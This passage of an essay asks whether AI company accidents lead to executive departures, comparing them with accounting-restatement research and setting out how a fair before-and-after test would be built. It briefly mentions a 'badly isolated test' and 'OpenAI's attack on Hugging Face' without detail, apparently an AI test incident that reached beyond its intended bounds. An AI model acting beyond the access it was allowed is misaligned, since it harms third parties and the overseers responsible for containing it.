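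These scores measure what companies have disclosed. A company that guards its models well but publishes nothing about it gets no credit, though secrecy about security is often reasonable. The scores also cover only the promises companies made to the White House. OpenAI could finish first a year after closing its Superalignment team because its promise of computing power to that team was not one of them.

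The study also assesses each company only once, so it does not compare conduct before and after a failure. To learn whether accidents weaken commitments, a researcher would need to score the same promises at regular intervals, at companies with and without accidents. Without that comparison, a researcher can't tell whether a promise lapsed, or a manager left, because of the accident.

### Where accounting is a poor guide

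Studies of fraud and restatements have the best data, but AI accidents differ from accounting failures in ways that affect who leaves.

In the United States, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports, so when the figures are wrong, everyone knows who signed them. No one signs an equivalent certification for a chatbot's training. Responsibility for Grok's outputs or for a badly isolated test could lie with an engineer, a contractor, the person who set the deadline or all of them. That makes it easier to scapegoat someone, and also easier for nobody to take the blame.

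The turnover rates in the fraud studies are probably too high for AI accidents that involved no dishonesty, because a board has less reason to dismiss someone for an honest error than for lying. Cruise is closer to the accounting cases than the other AI companies are, since it admitted to filing a false report.

Skilled AI researchers are also harder to replace than finance chiefs. A board can usually hire a new finance chief within months, but a head of research may take a team to a competitor. This should make boards slower to fire researchers and researchers quicker to quit. The accounting studies mostly concern people who became less employable because of a scandal, but an AI researcher who resigns over safety may become more attractive to a rival.

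A restatement is also mainly about the past. The company has to correct its books, but few managers will doubt that it should keep producing accounts. After an AI accident, leaders may disagree about whether to build the next model at all. Studies that count dismissals were not designed to detect people who leave because they lost that argument.

### What to expect at an AI company

If the findings on powerful chief executives carry over to AI companies, a founder who controls the company should usually keep his job after a failure, and the executive in charge of the failed product should be more likely to lose his. The person who deals with regulators may also be at risk, especially if the company concealed something. Where an owner or an independent board can dismiss the chief executive, both he and his deputies should be at risk. A controlling founder who stepped down over an accident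 while his deputies kept their jobs would count against this prediction, but a few such cases would not refute it, since 29% of founders in the accounting study lost their jobs.

Departures should continue after the news coverage ends. The restatement studies followed people for two or three years, and a similar test of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have to run until at least July 2028. But a longer period also includes more people who would have left anyway. The fairest test would compare departures in the two years after a failure with those in the two years before it, and with those at a similar company over the same four years. The figures published so far do not show how quickly most people left, so they do not support linking a departure to an accident because it came a week later.

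The most fragile groups should be those with a strong faultline, where the failure forces a choice between the two sides. Anyone who wants to test this has to write down the dividing lines before the failure, because in a group of ten leaders some attribute will nearly always separate those who left from those who stayed, and it will look like the cause.
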